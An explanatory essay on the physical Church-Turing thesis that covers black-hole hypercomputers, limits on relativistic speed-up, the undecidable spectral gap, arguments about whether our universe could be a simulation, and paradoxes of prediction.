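Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is one that a Turing machine can compute | A working hypercomputer |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A natural process that no Turing machine can simulate, even if nobody can use it to compute |
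| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behavior of every physical system, to any chosen accuracy | An undecidable question about how a system behaves |

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. If a Turing machine can calculate everything about how physical systems behave, it can simulate them, and if it can simulate every system, it can simulate every computer. The reverse implications fail. For example, one Turing machine can simulate every step of another, but no Turing machine can determine in all cases whether another will halt. Physicists have found undecidable questions of this sort about idealised materials, which cast doubt on the super-bold thesis but not the bold one. A system that could produce random digits forever would also refute the super-bold thesis, because no Turing machine can compute an endless random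 sequence.

Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to call any of the three theses true, because each fails in some theoretical models. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) agrees that nobody knows which versions are correct, and raises the question of whether we could ever confirm that a system exceeds a Turing machine. Testing alone could not confirm this, because some Turing machine could produce any finite set of answers from a stored table. We would have to rely on a theory of how the device works.

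The original Church-Turing thesis is about people calculating by rule. The modest physical thesis is the claim that there are no hypercomputers, so it cannot be the reason why there are none. People sometimes mistakenly treat the thesis as a law that forbids hypercomputers. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), for instance, states that nobody has shown any such device to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis".

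In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, tried to extend Turing's argument from people to machines. A person writes one symbol at a time, but a machine with many parts can change any number of symbols at once, so Gandy replaced Turing's assumptions about people with principles about mechanisms. Their physical basis is that a machine's parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that effects cannot travel arbitrarily fast. He proved that a deterministic machine that works in separate steps and obeys these principles can compute only what a Turing machine can. The proof is mathematical, but whether a real device obeys the principles is a question of physics. Each state of Gandy's machines must also follow from the one before. His proof therefore does not cover a device that gives its answer after infinitely many steps, because no step comes immediately before the answer.

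Deutsch holds that physics alone determines what computers can compute. In a passage that Müller quotes, he goes further and argues that the computable functions have no special status within mathematics and stand out only because the laws of physics allow machines to compute them. One reason to doubt this is that logicians proposed four very different definitions of computability in 1936, without referring to physical law, and all four turned out to define the same functions. But those logicians were all trying to describe what people can do with pencil and paper, which itself depends on physics. Deutsch's conclusion about machines holds either way, because machines could compute more if the laws of nature allowed infinitely many steps in a finite time.

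### A machine that keeps accelerating

In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl imagined a machine that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. After *n* steps, 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds have passed, so the machine carries out infinitely many steps within one second. To find out whether a program halts, we could have this machine run it, switch on a lamp if it halts, and check after one second whether the lamp is on.

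Müller objects that such a machine has no last step to determine its final state. He builds on a 1954 puzzle by the philosopher James Thomson, who imagined a lamp switched on and off infinitely many times in a finite period and argued that it could be neither on nor off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that there is no contradiction, because the description covers only the time before the end and implies nothing about the lamp afterwards. Müller turns this reply into a dilemma. If nothing follows about the accelerating machine's state after one second, it has no output. But if we add a rule that a display keeps whatever the machine wrote on it last, a machine that writes each digit of π over the previous one would leave the display showing the last digit of π, which does not exist.

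This seems less of a problem for the halting lamp, which changes at most once. We could adopt a rule that a display keeps its final value if it stops changing and has no defined result if it never stops. The lamp then gives the right answer and the π display gives none, without contradiction. Müller considers machines of this limited kind and replies that an unlit lamp would have to be the effect of infinitely many steps, which he does not think a mechanism can achieve. This is a claim about physical causes, and he sees little hope of proving that hypercomputation is contradictory.

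The accelerating machine conflicts with physics. Any part that moved a centimetre in each step would have to travel faster than light from the 35th step onwards. The 144th step would take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a scale at which physicists do not expect existing theories of space and time to work. Andréka, Madarász and colleagues defend the black hole proposal in *Relativistic computation* (2017), but they call the accelerating machine a fairy tale and use it only to introduce their own design.

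### The observer and the rotating black hole

The black hole design slows down the observer rather than speeding up the computer. According to special relativity, a clock on a fast spaceship runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. If the ship kept accelerating hard enough, an infinite time could pass on Earth during a finite time on board. The acceleration would have to grow without limit, which would kill the traveller. No moment in the traveller's life would come after the whole of the infinite computation, so the traveller could learn that a program halts but never that it runs forever.

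Gravity also slows clocks. A clock at the bottom of a tower runs slightly slower than one at the top, as a Harvard experiment confirmed in 1960, and satellite navigation has to allow for the effect. Near a black hole that does not rotate, the slowing grows without limit closer to the event horizon, the surface beyond which nothing can return. But an observer needs ever more thrust to hover closer to the horizon, and one who falls in freely will miss the computer's later signals.

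A rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first, because the rotation has a repelling effect similar to centrifugal force. According to general relativity, an observer on a suitable path reaches the inner horizon after a finite time on her own clock, and by then she has received every signal the computer will ever send. Physicists call this kind of spacetime a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. In it, a computer can follow an endless path that lies entirely in the past of a single event that an observer can reach.

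Etesi and Németi worked out suitable paths in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. The computer circles the black hole in a stable orbit and the observer falls freely, so neither has to withstand any acceleration. The two horizons are at the radii *m* ± √(*m*² − *a*²), where *m* measures the black hole's mass and *a* its rotation, both expressed as lengths. A non-rotating black hole would not work, because *a* is zero and so the inner radius is zero too. At a black hole like the one in the centre of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about four million Suns, the observer would fall from the outer to the inner horizon in roughly a minute or less.

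The device decides whether a program halts as follows.

1. The observer gives the computer the program and its input, writes "never halts" in a notebook, and sets off for the black hole.
2. The computer runs the program. It sends a signal if the program halts, and otherwise sends nothing.
3. If the signal reaches the observer, she changes her answer to "halts".
4. Once she has crossed the inner horizon, no signal can still be on its way along this route, so the answer in her notebook is correct.

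If a signal arrives, the observer can check that it is not stray light. Etesi and Németi point out that she can estimate from its arrival time when the computer sent it, then repeat the relevant part of the computation herself. She has no similar check if no signal arrives. If the program searches for a contradiction in set theory, she learns whether set theory is consistent.

### Why the device does not contradict the halting theorem

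The device consists of two ordinary computers, but together they are not a Turing machine, because the answer can depend on infinitely many steps. The usual contradiction would require a device D that determines whether D itself halts and then does the opposite. The computer outside the black hole would have to simulate all of D, including the observer's fall. But it can only run ordinary programs step by step, so the simulation would never reach the moment when she crosses the inner horizon. Like an oracle, the device decides halting for Turing machines but not for devices like itself.

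The computer also cannot answer some questions about ordinary programs, such as whether a program halts on *every* input. It can signal only what it has established after finitely many steps. It cannot signal "yes" because it never finishes checking all the inputs. It cannot signal "no" because no finite run shows that the program runs forever on some input. More elaborate arrangements of spacetime might settle this question, but Etesi and Németi give a general reason why no design can compute everything. Anyone who designs a device has to describe it in a finite text. All such texts can go on one list, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the functions on whole numbers cannot. There are therefore functions that no such device can compute, whatever the laws of physics are.

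### Physical objections and the defenders' answers

The design assumes that the computer never breaks down and has unlimited memory and energy. Wüthrich (2014), in a paper on how such a computer could report its result to the observer, calls these assumptions unrealistic but consistent with the known laws of physics. Unlimited memory is essential because a finite wait is enough for a machine with finite memory. Cockshott, Mackenzie and Michaelson, in *Non-classical computing*, reject every proposal that needs a completed infinity, which they consider contradictory. But general relativity describes the computer's endless path without contradiction, so their objections from physics are stronger.

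Blueshift is one physical difficulty. The computer's signals reach the observer at ever shorter intervals and ever higher frequencies, so steady progress reports would deliver unlimited energy and burn her. Etesi and Németi avoid this by having the computer send at most one short message. But starlight is blueshifted too, and Wüthrich notes that the observer survives only if this radiation fades quickly enough. A single message sent very late would also be too compressed for her to recognise.

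*Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier* (2006) suggests several ways around this, and Wüthrich finds a weakness in each. The computer could move away from the black hole as it works, which would lower the frequency of its signals, but this might take unlimited energy. A messenger could follow the observer in with the news, but an observer who has met no messenger cannot tell whether one is still coming. Or the computer could keep feeding matter to the black hole and signal by changing the pattern, but it might run out of matter because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Wüthrich himself suggests using pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated at any distance. Standard theorems in quantum mechanics rule out sending messages this way. He argues that they may not apply here, but admits that his protocol is only a possibility.

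The observer must also know when she has crossed the inner horizon, because until then the absence of a signal does not prove that none will come. Wüthrich considers this the most serious obstacle apart from communication. Nothing at the horizon marks its location, and under mild assumptions no observations made from inside a spacetime can determine its overall structure.

It is also doubtful that she could cross the inner horizon. Blueshift amplifies any small disturbance that falls in, and calculations suggest that the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite there. Etesi and Németi reply by citing the physicist Amos Ori's results, which show that a body would be stretched only negligibly. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, the stretching is less than one part in 10⁵⁵ a million years after the original disturbance. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration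 Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue against a safe crossing by appealing to a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which anyone who tries to cross burns up.

At the inner horizon, general relativity also stops determining the future from the past. Roger Penrose conjectured that this does not happen in realistic conditions, an idea called strong cosmic censorship. Determinism fails in this way in every Malament-Hogarth spacetime, and *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) studies the connection. If a sufficiently strong form of the conjecture is true, the device cannot work.

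The last difficulty is that black holes evaporate, according to Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that they give off radiation and slowly lose mass. A black hole of ten million solar masses would last about 10⁸⁸ years, but the device needs it to last forever. Etesi and Németi used general relativity without quantum effects to design the device, and they concede that evaporation could make it fail.

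Borsten and Kim consider keeping the black hole from evaporating by surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature. Very energetic particles are exponentially rare in this radiation, but over an infinite time one will almost certainly destroy the computer. If the computer can withstand an energy *E*, its expected lifetime grows roughly like *e* to the power *E*/*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and an energy of one electronvolt, which is too little to break a typical chemical bond, the exponent is about 10¹⁸, so the expected lifetime is extremely long but finite.

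### A limit on finite speed-up

Borsten and Kim also ask how much a *finite* computation can gain from relativity. In flat spacetime, the observer has to accelerate to gain anything. Their limit on the gain comes from the Unruh effect. Quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm. In units where the speed of light, Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant ħ all equal 1, the temperature is *a*/(2π), where *a* is now the acceleration.

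Suppose the computer stays where it is and the observer leaves at high speed, with a constant acceleration *a* back towards the computer. She slows down, turns round and returns, like a ball thrown into the air. If the trip takes a time τ on her clock, special relativity gives the time on the computer's clock as

τ_comp = (2/*a*) sinh(*a*τ/2),

where sinh *x* = (*e*ˣ − *e*⁻ˣ)/2, which grows exponentially. The speed-up α is the computer's time divided by hers:

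α = τ_comp/τ = sinh(*a*τ/2) / (*a*τ/2).

If she can survive temperatures up to T, her acceleration can be at most 2πT, so *a*τ/2 is at most πTτ. For every positive *x*, (sinh *x*)/*x* is smaller than *e*ˣ. The speed-up is therefore smaller than *e* to the power πTτ, and taking natural logarithms gives

ln α / τ ≤ πT.

The left side is the number of times the speed-up grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, per unit of the observer's time. Physicists call each such increase an e-fold. In ordinary units the right side is π*k*T/ħ, which at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ e-folds per second.

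The bound excludes an infinite speed-up, because a finite temperature and a finite time always give a finite α. But it permits speed-ups so large that it hardly restricts finite computations. In one second, α could grow to more than 50 trillion digits. Simulating the earlier 400-bit machine to the end could take about 8 × 10¹⁰³ years. At the acceleration that corresponds to 300 kelvin, those years could pass for the computer while little more than two trillionths of a second passed for the observer.

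Other limits would stop her long before the heat did. She would have to accelerate at more than 10²¹ times the gravity at the Earth's surface. Giving even one electron the speed needed for this trip would take far more energy than all the matter in the observable universe contains. The computer would have to keep running for 8 × 10¹⁰³ years.

Borsten and Kim find similar or stricter limits in several other spacetimes, and present the result as a limit on time analogous to the Bekenstein bound on memory. One example is anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, where general relativity alone would allow an infinite speed-up. There the computer is exposed to the heat, and a sufficiently energetic particle eventually destroys it.

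Their argument is weaker for rotating black holes. A single dive can exceed the bound, although α remains finite because the computer's lifetime is finite. To show that nobody can exceed the bound in the long run, they have to assume that the observer cannot cross the inner horizon and repeat the dive in another black hole. They also rely on conjectures about quantum gravity to rule out black holes that never evaporate. The case against the black hole computer is therefore strong but partly conjectural, and it rests entirely on physics.

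The paper also assumes that the observer and the computer are both large physical bodies. If a machine could scan someone's mind, send the data as a beam of light and rebuild the person at the other end, no time would pass for that person on the way, and the acceleration limit would not apply. Borsten and Kim mention this possibility, along with quantum teleportation, but exclude both from their analysis. In flat spacetime, such a traveller still could not decide the halting problem, because the beam has to return after some finite time on the computer's clock, and a program that is still running then may halt later.

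### A wave that no Turing machine can calculate

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a different possible exception to the physical theses, in the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions. They described an initial wave that a Turing machine can calculate to any accuracy but that develops into one no Turing machine can calculate. This can happen because waves arriving at a point from all directions combine to produce a height that depends partly on how steep the initial wave was. A curve with computable heights can still have an uncomputable slope if it contains finer and finer detail that no program can track.

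If such a wave could exist, it would refute the bold and super-bold theses. Copeland and Shagrir note that it would not refute the modest one, assuming that a spreading wave is not a computing process. It is not known whether the initial wave is physically possible. Preparing it would require controlling detail at arbitrarily small scales, and matter made of atoms does not have such detail.

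## The argument that the universe cannot be a simulation

The simulation hypothesis says that our universe is a computation running on a computer in some other universe. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for taking it seriously. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that simulating our universe is logically impossible because no algorithm could reproduce every truth about it. They rely partly on a theorem about materials, which shows that no algorithm can answer a certain common question in physics in every case.

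### The spectral gap

A finite quantum system, such as a group of interacting atoms, can have only certain energies. Its lowest-energy state is called the ground state, and the spectral gap is the difference between that energy and the next one up. In a material with a gap, particles far apart are nearly independent of each other at very low temperatures. If a change in the material closes the gap, distant particles can become strongly correlated and the material can enter a new phase.

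In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) study a square grid of identical particles, *L* along each side, as *L* grows without limit. They call the system gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap between that state's energy and the next energy level stays above some fixed positive number for all large *L*. They call it gapless if the energies just above the ground state merge into a continuous range. Some systems are neither, but the proof uses only systems that are one or the other.

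Each particle interacts only with its neighbours, and the interactions are the same everywhere, so three finite matrices (tables of numbers) describe the whole system. The spectral gap problem is to determine from these matrices whether the system is gapped or gapless. Physicists have worked on particular cases for decades, such as the chains of magnetic particles in Duncan Haldane's 1983 conjecture. Cubitt and his co-authors proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

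### How a grid of particles can encode a computation

The proof uses a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input. For each input number *n*, the proof constructs a set of interactions for which the grid is gapped if the machine halts on *n* and gapless if it runs forever. The construction has five parts.

1. **The record.** The physicist Richard Feynman had the idea of designing interactions whose ground state contains the complete history of a computation. The interactions add energy to any arrangement in which one step does not follow correctly from the step before, so a faultless record has the lowest energy. For a computation of *T* steps, this ground state is (1/√*T*) Σ |*t*⟩|ψₜ⟩, a quantum combination of all the machine's configurations ψₜ, each labelled with its time *t*.
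2. **The input.** The digits of *n* determine an angle that appears in one of the matrices. A quantum algorithm called phase estimation reads the digits from this angle and passes them to the universal machine. The matrices therefore stay the same size however large *n* is.
3. **The penalty.** Another interaction adds energy if the machine reaches its halting state. But halting is only one moment in the record, and the effect of the penalty shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.
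4. **The copies.** To make the effect larger, the grid runs many copies of the machine. Another set of interactions makes the particles behave like tiles that fit together only in a pattern of squares of many sizes, each size a power of 4 and each repeating across the grid. One edge of every square holds a copy of the machine, with a tape as long as the edge. If the machine halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a small amount of energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total grows without limit. If the machine never halts, there is no penalty, and a small correction keeps the lowest energy below zero.
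5. **The gap.** Each particle also has an extra state, which we can call "off". The grid has zero energy when every particle is off, and any mixture of "on" and "off" particles has an energy of at least 1. When every particle is on, the total energy is the energy of the computation plus that of a second layer, which is a standard gapless system.

If the machine halts, the energy of the computation rises without limit as the grid grows. The ground state then has every particle off, and every other state has energy at least 1 higher. If the machine never halts, the grid has a lower energy with every particle on, and the second layer provides a continuous range of energies just above it. An algorithm that could always detect a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

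The construction also produces individual grids for which the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether there is a gap. For example, if *n* makes the machine search for a contradiction in ZF, the grid is gapless provided that ZF is consistent, but ZF cannot prove that it is gapless.

### What the proof idealises

A computer with enough time and memory can calculate the gap of any finite grid to any accuracy. The difficulty is determining from finite grids what happens as they keep growing. If the machine halts only after a very long run, the grid looks gapless until it is large enough for the copies to finish, and then a gap of size 1 suddenly appears. Cubitt and colleagues show that no algorithm can calculate this threshold in general. A real sample of such a material would not help, because the sample is finite and the threshold might be larger.

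They also call their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. In a later version of the proof, for one-dimensional chains, the result does not always survive such changes. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) examines a chain in which special markers separate the copies of the machine. Under the original interactions, the markers slightly lower the chain's energy, but this reduction shrinks extremely fast as the distance between them increases. If each marker also adds an energy ε, however small, then widely spaced markers no longer lower the total. A finite calculation on chains up to a length that depends on ε then determines whether the system has a gap. The proof covers one kind of change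 to one family of chains, but real interactions never match a formula exactly, so it is doubtful that any actual material has the undecidable behavior.

The theorem doesn't depend on the details of the edges. Earlier proofs concerned finite systems with specified boundaries, and what happens at the boundaries can affect the gap. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) prove in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* that the problem remains undecidable for an infinite chain with no boundary. They also give an algorithm that computes upper limits on the gap, which get as close to the true value as we like if it runs for long enough. For a much-studied magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons, they find that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours.

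These upper limits make the problem one-sided, like the halting problem. Suppose we know that a system's gap is either zero or at least 1. If the system is gapless, the upper limit will eventually fall below 1, which proves that the gap is zero. If there is a gap, the limit will never fall below 1, but no general method can determine when we have waited long enough to conclude this.

### Computable steps and undecidable questions

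The spectral gap result does not refute the bold physical thesis, because a Turing machine may still be able to simulate every step of a process whose long-run behavior is undecidable. Copeland and Shagrir note that such undecidable questions typically have no time limit. Their examples include whether the solar system is stable and whether a moving system will keep repeating the same motion.

The clearest illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970. It takes place on an unlimited grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Suppose the only live squares are three in a horizontal row. The middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the two at the ends have one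 each and die. The squares directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours and come alive. The row is now vertical, and one step later it is horizontal again.

Any laptop can run the game. A pattern can spread by at most one square per step in each direction, so one that starts inside a 100 × 100 box is still inside a 2,100 × 2,100 box after a thousand steps. Updating every square that could change at each step takes about 1.5 billion updates in total, which a laptop can do in seconds. The computer may update the squares one at a time, even though they change simultaneously in the game, and the result is the same.

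Some long-run questions about the game are undecidable, because some patterns work as Turing machines. These machines can use gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, as signals. We can arrange such a machine so that, if it halts, it sends a glider to a distant square that otherwise stays dead. A method that could always determine whether a given square will ever come alive would then solve the halting problem. But we can find out whether the square is alive at step 1,000 by running the game for a thousand steps, and the laptop can calculate each step without determining whether the square will ever come alive.

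### The argument from a theory of everything

A theory of quantum gravity would combine quantum mechanics with general relativity and explain how space and time arise. Nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Faizal and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that its computable part would be a formal theory, which they call F_QG.

| Step in the argument | Kind of premise |
|---|---|
| F_QG is consistent, includes arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine can list | Assumption about a future physical theory |
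| Some true sentences in the language of F_QG have no proof in F_QG | Theorem, given the assumption |
| A larger theory can add a "truth predicate" T that certifies these truths | Definition |
| The truth predicate is at work in nature | Claim about physics |
| A simulation is an algorithm, so it can reproduce F_QG but not what T adds | Definition of a simulation, and a claim about what running an algorithm can reproduce |
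| Therefore no simulation can reproduce our universe | Conclusion |

Gödel's incompleteness theorem does apply to any theory that meets the first condition. Faizal and his co-authors also use a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Chaitin showed that such a theory cannot prove that any particular string of digits has a complexity above a certain limit, even though nearly all long strings do. Faizal and his co-authors take the theorem to show that F_QG can neither prove nor disprove any sentence above a certain complexity, and suggest that the detailed states of black holes may therefore be impossible to derive. This does not follow from Chaitin's theorem, because a theory can easily prove that a very long random string equals itself, although that sentence is roughly as complex as the string.

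The truth predicate is meant to identify true sentences that F_QG cannot prove. *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025), a companion paper, gives the predicate the value 1 for such sentences. We can define a predicate like this without contradiction, just as we can define the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, although no machine can list it.

However, one of the conditions that Faizal and colleagues impose on T would defeat its purpose. They require every sentence that T certifies to hold in every model of F_QG, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any such sentence in this kind of language can be proved from the axioms, so T could never certify an unprovable truth. We can repair the definition by requiring only that the sentence hold in the one structure the theory is supposed to describe.

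The paper then suggests that T "would also be actualized in nature", just as Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, describes actual gravity. If so, a computer could simulate at most the part of the universe that F_QG covers, and the paper therefore calls the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

### Proving things and running things

*Provability vs. Execution*, a December 2025 comment by Evan Redden, objects that this argument confuses what a theory can prove with what an algorithm can do. A theory may be unable to prove some facts about a system even though a program can easily apply the system's rules. Redden's example is the Game of Life. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a newsletter article, makes the same objection. The original authors do not appear to have replied to either in print.

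Applying the argument to the Game of Life makes the objection clearer. We can write a formal theory whose axioms are the rules of the game and those of arithmetic. The theory is consistent and a machine can list its axioms, so by Gödel's theorem there are truths it cannot prove. One might be that a certain square never comes alive. We can also add a truth predicate that certifies all of these truths. If an algorithm could reproduce only what the theory proves, laptops could not run the game, but they do.

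But laptops do run the Game of Life, and they leave nothing out, because every square has the correct value at every step. If a square never comes alive in the game, it also never comes alive in a simulation that runs forever. The programmer doesn't have to add this fact separately, because it is a fact about all the steps taken together.

The theorems and definitions are therefore not enough to establish the conclusion. The argument also needs the claim that T is at work in nature, and that claim helps only if it means that some physical process does something no algorithm can reproduce. According to Redden, the universe would then have to settle an undecidable question to get from one state to the next. This would make the bold version of the physical Church-Turing thesis false, so the premise is a claim about physics that logic neither establishes nor rules out. The uncomputable wave that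 Pour-El and Richards described would be an example of such a process if it could exist, but nobody has observed one.

### Evidence that nature goes beyond algorithms

Faizal and colleagues regard undecidable problems in physics as evidence for their premise, including the spectral gap problem and the problem of whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. These results concern idealised systems with no limit on size or time. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, notes that no experiment can measure the undecidable properties, so they do not conflict with the physical Church-Turing thesis. A single material also cannot be undecidable, just as a single program cannot.

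The paper's black hole example has a further problem, which is that even if nobody can derive the exact state of some black hole from the laws of physics, a simulation could still include that state in its starting data. Someone who runs the Game of Life similarly chooses which squares are alive at the beginning. Physicists generally expect a black hole of a given size to have only finitely many distinguishable states, so a finite description would be enough.

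Further support comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians cannot be computers because they can see that Gödel's unprovable sentences are true. The usual reply is that such a sentence is true only if its theory is consistent, and people have no reliable way to tell whether an arbitrary theory is. A computer can prove that if the theory is consistent, then the sentence is true. Their argument works only if people can do more than this, and nobody has shown that they can.

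Faizal and his co-authors also cite the physicist Igor Novikov's principle that travel into the past can never produce an inconsistent history. The principle constrains a whole history at once, which is unusual in physics but not necessarily beyond algorithms. The rules of sudoku constrain the whole grid, and computers solve sudoku easily. Their last example is the theory that gravity causes quantum states to collapse into definite outcomes. Penrose believes this process is not computable, but that is a conjecture. If the outcomes are merely random, a simulator could provide random numbers. Wolpert observes that his mathematical treatment of simulation extends to random processes by giving the Turing machine a second tape filled with random bits.

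### Computers in other universes

Even if our universe did something that no Turing machine can reproduce, someone might still be able to simulate it. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson separates the question of whether a Turing machine can simulate physics from whether someone is simulating us. Our laws could be computable without anyone computing them, or they could be uncomputable and our simulators could live in a universe where hypercomputers are ordinary machines. To exclude the second possibility, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that no possible universe contains such machines, but they instead assume that a simulation has to be an algorithm. A universe with an oracle for the halting problem involves no contradiction, so calling a simulation of our universe "logically impossible" is too strong even if they are right about our physics.

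Wolpert starts from the opposite premise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumes that a Turing machine can compute how a universe develops, and that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with as much memory as it needs. He then proves that one universe can simulate another, and that a universe satisfying both assumptions can simulate itself. Self-simulation is possible because, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, we can write a program that obtains its own complete text and uses it in a calculation. Such a program can simulate the universe along with the computer it is running on, although the simulation falls further and further behind the original.

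In Wolpert's mathematical framework, a simulation inside another need not be less powerful than the one above, and infinite chains of simulations are consistent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025). This contradicts a common argument that simulations must lose power at each level, so that any chain has to end. Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about simulated universes are undecidable, so undecidability is a normal feature of universes that computers can simulate. He doesn't claim that our own universe satisfies his assumptions, or that our laws of physics would allow anyone to build the necessary computer.

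A different argument against the simulation hypothesis relies openly on physics. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it, because of the energy needed to process information and the limits on how much information a region of space can hold. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* summarises the dispute and its writers' published response, which objects that Vazza's argument does not address the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. His calculation can show at most that simulating our universe is impossible for anyone whose laws of physics resemble ours, and a universe with different laws might not have the same limits on energy and information.

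## Predicting a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who took the universe to be deterministic, imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If this intellect could also analyse all that data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Chaos and quantum chance are the usual reasons for doubting that anyone could predict so much. A simpler reason, which would remain without them, is that someone could show the prediction to a device built to do the opposite.

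### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes as input a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. It is deterministic and easy to build, since it needs only a switch that reverses its input.

The box flashes red if the prediction is "green" and green if the prediction is "red". Let 1 stand for green and 0 for red, and let P be the prediction and A the light that flashes. The box makes A = not-P, but a correct prediction requires P = A. Together these give P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so neither prediction can be correct. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

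Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the contradiction arises only if the prediction is correct, the box receives it, and the box works properly. Any two of these can be true together. For example, someone who keeps a prediction secret from the box can be right.

The outcome is still deterministic and predictable, even by the computer that makes the announcement. Suppose the computer announces "red" whenever it cannot find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this rule can work out that the green light will flash, and the computer could print that conclusion on a sheet of paper that never reaches the box. It just cannot give the correct answer to the box.

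### Popper, Scriven and the time to calculate

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that classical physics, like quantum physics, limits prediction. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, finds two obstacles to prediction in Popper's work. The physical obstacle is that once a system has information about its predictor, its behavior depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself. The logical obstacle, which relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, is that a predictor might have to say in advance whether it will be able to answer a question that its own information leaves undecidable.

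The box with two lights defeats its predictor by obeying a deterministic rule, so Popper's conclusion that the universe as a whole is not deterministic doesn't follow. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers also found a gap in the argument from Gödel's theorem. Engineers could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it is given a mathematical question, and the predictor could easily predict its own message.

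In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person who wants to avoid being predictable. This person has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, works out what the prediction must be without being told, and does something else.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument requires the predictor and the person each to work out the result of the other's calculation. If each has to follow the other's calculation to its end, each needs more time than the other, so they can't both finish. We can always imagine a predictor fast enough for a given person, or a person fast enough for a given predictor, but not both at once.

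The box with two lights avoids this objection because it does not calculate the prediction. The predictor can take a billion years, and the box then needs only enough time to reverse one input. The predictor must give its answer before the box responds. Otherwise it could wait until current was already flowing to the green lamp and then announce "green", which would report the outcome instead of predicting it.

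### Predictors inside and outside the universe

In 2010 Rummens and Cuypers revived the debate by distinguishing embedded predictors from external ones. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it predicts, so its predictions are events in that universe. An external predictor is outside the universe, and nothing inside can receive its predictions. Rummens and Cuypers assume the embedded predictor has unlimited information and computing power, so its failure can't be due to a lack of either.

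Suppose an embedded predictor must press a red or green button at 11:59, and the box flashes the opposite colour at noon. In a deterministic universe, the state at 11:00 already determines both events. If the predictor is going to press red, an external observer who knows the state and the laws can calculate this and correctly predict that the box will flash green.

The laws and the earlier state fix both the button P and the light A. The external observer can still predict correctly, because its prediction is a third quantity that it can set equal to A without affecting anything. The embedded predictor's prediction is P itself, so it succeeds only if P = A. The laws and the earlier state already determine whether that condition holds, and the box is built so that it doesn't.

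In most cases the extra condition causes no trouble. An astronomer's computer pulls on Jupiter by gravity, but far too weakly to spoil a prediction of the planet's orbit. Ismael gives the tides in New Zealand as another case where predicting has a negligible effect. She contrasts this with elections and stock markets, where people change their behavior in response to others' predictions.

### Whether the obstacle is logical or physical

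Laplace's predictor seems bound to succeed, but a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted seems bound to defeat it, so philosophers have looked for what goes wrong. Ismael thinks physics prevents anything inside the universe from having the knowledge the predictor needs. In Newton's mechanics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if nothing else exists that could interfere. The predictor would therefore need to know that its list is complete, and no number of local observations can establish that.

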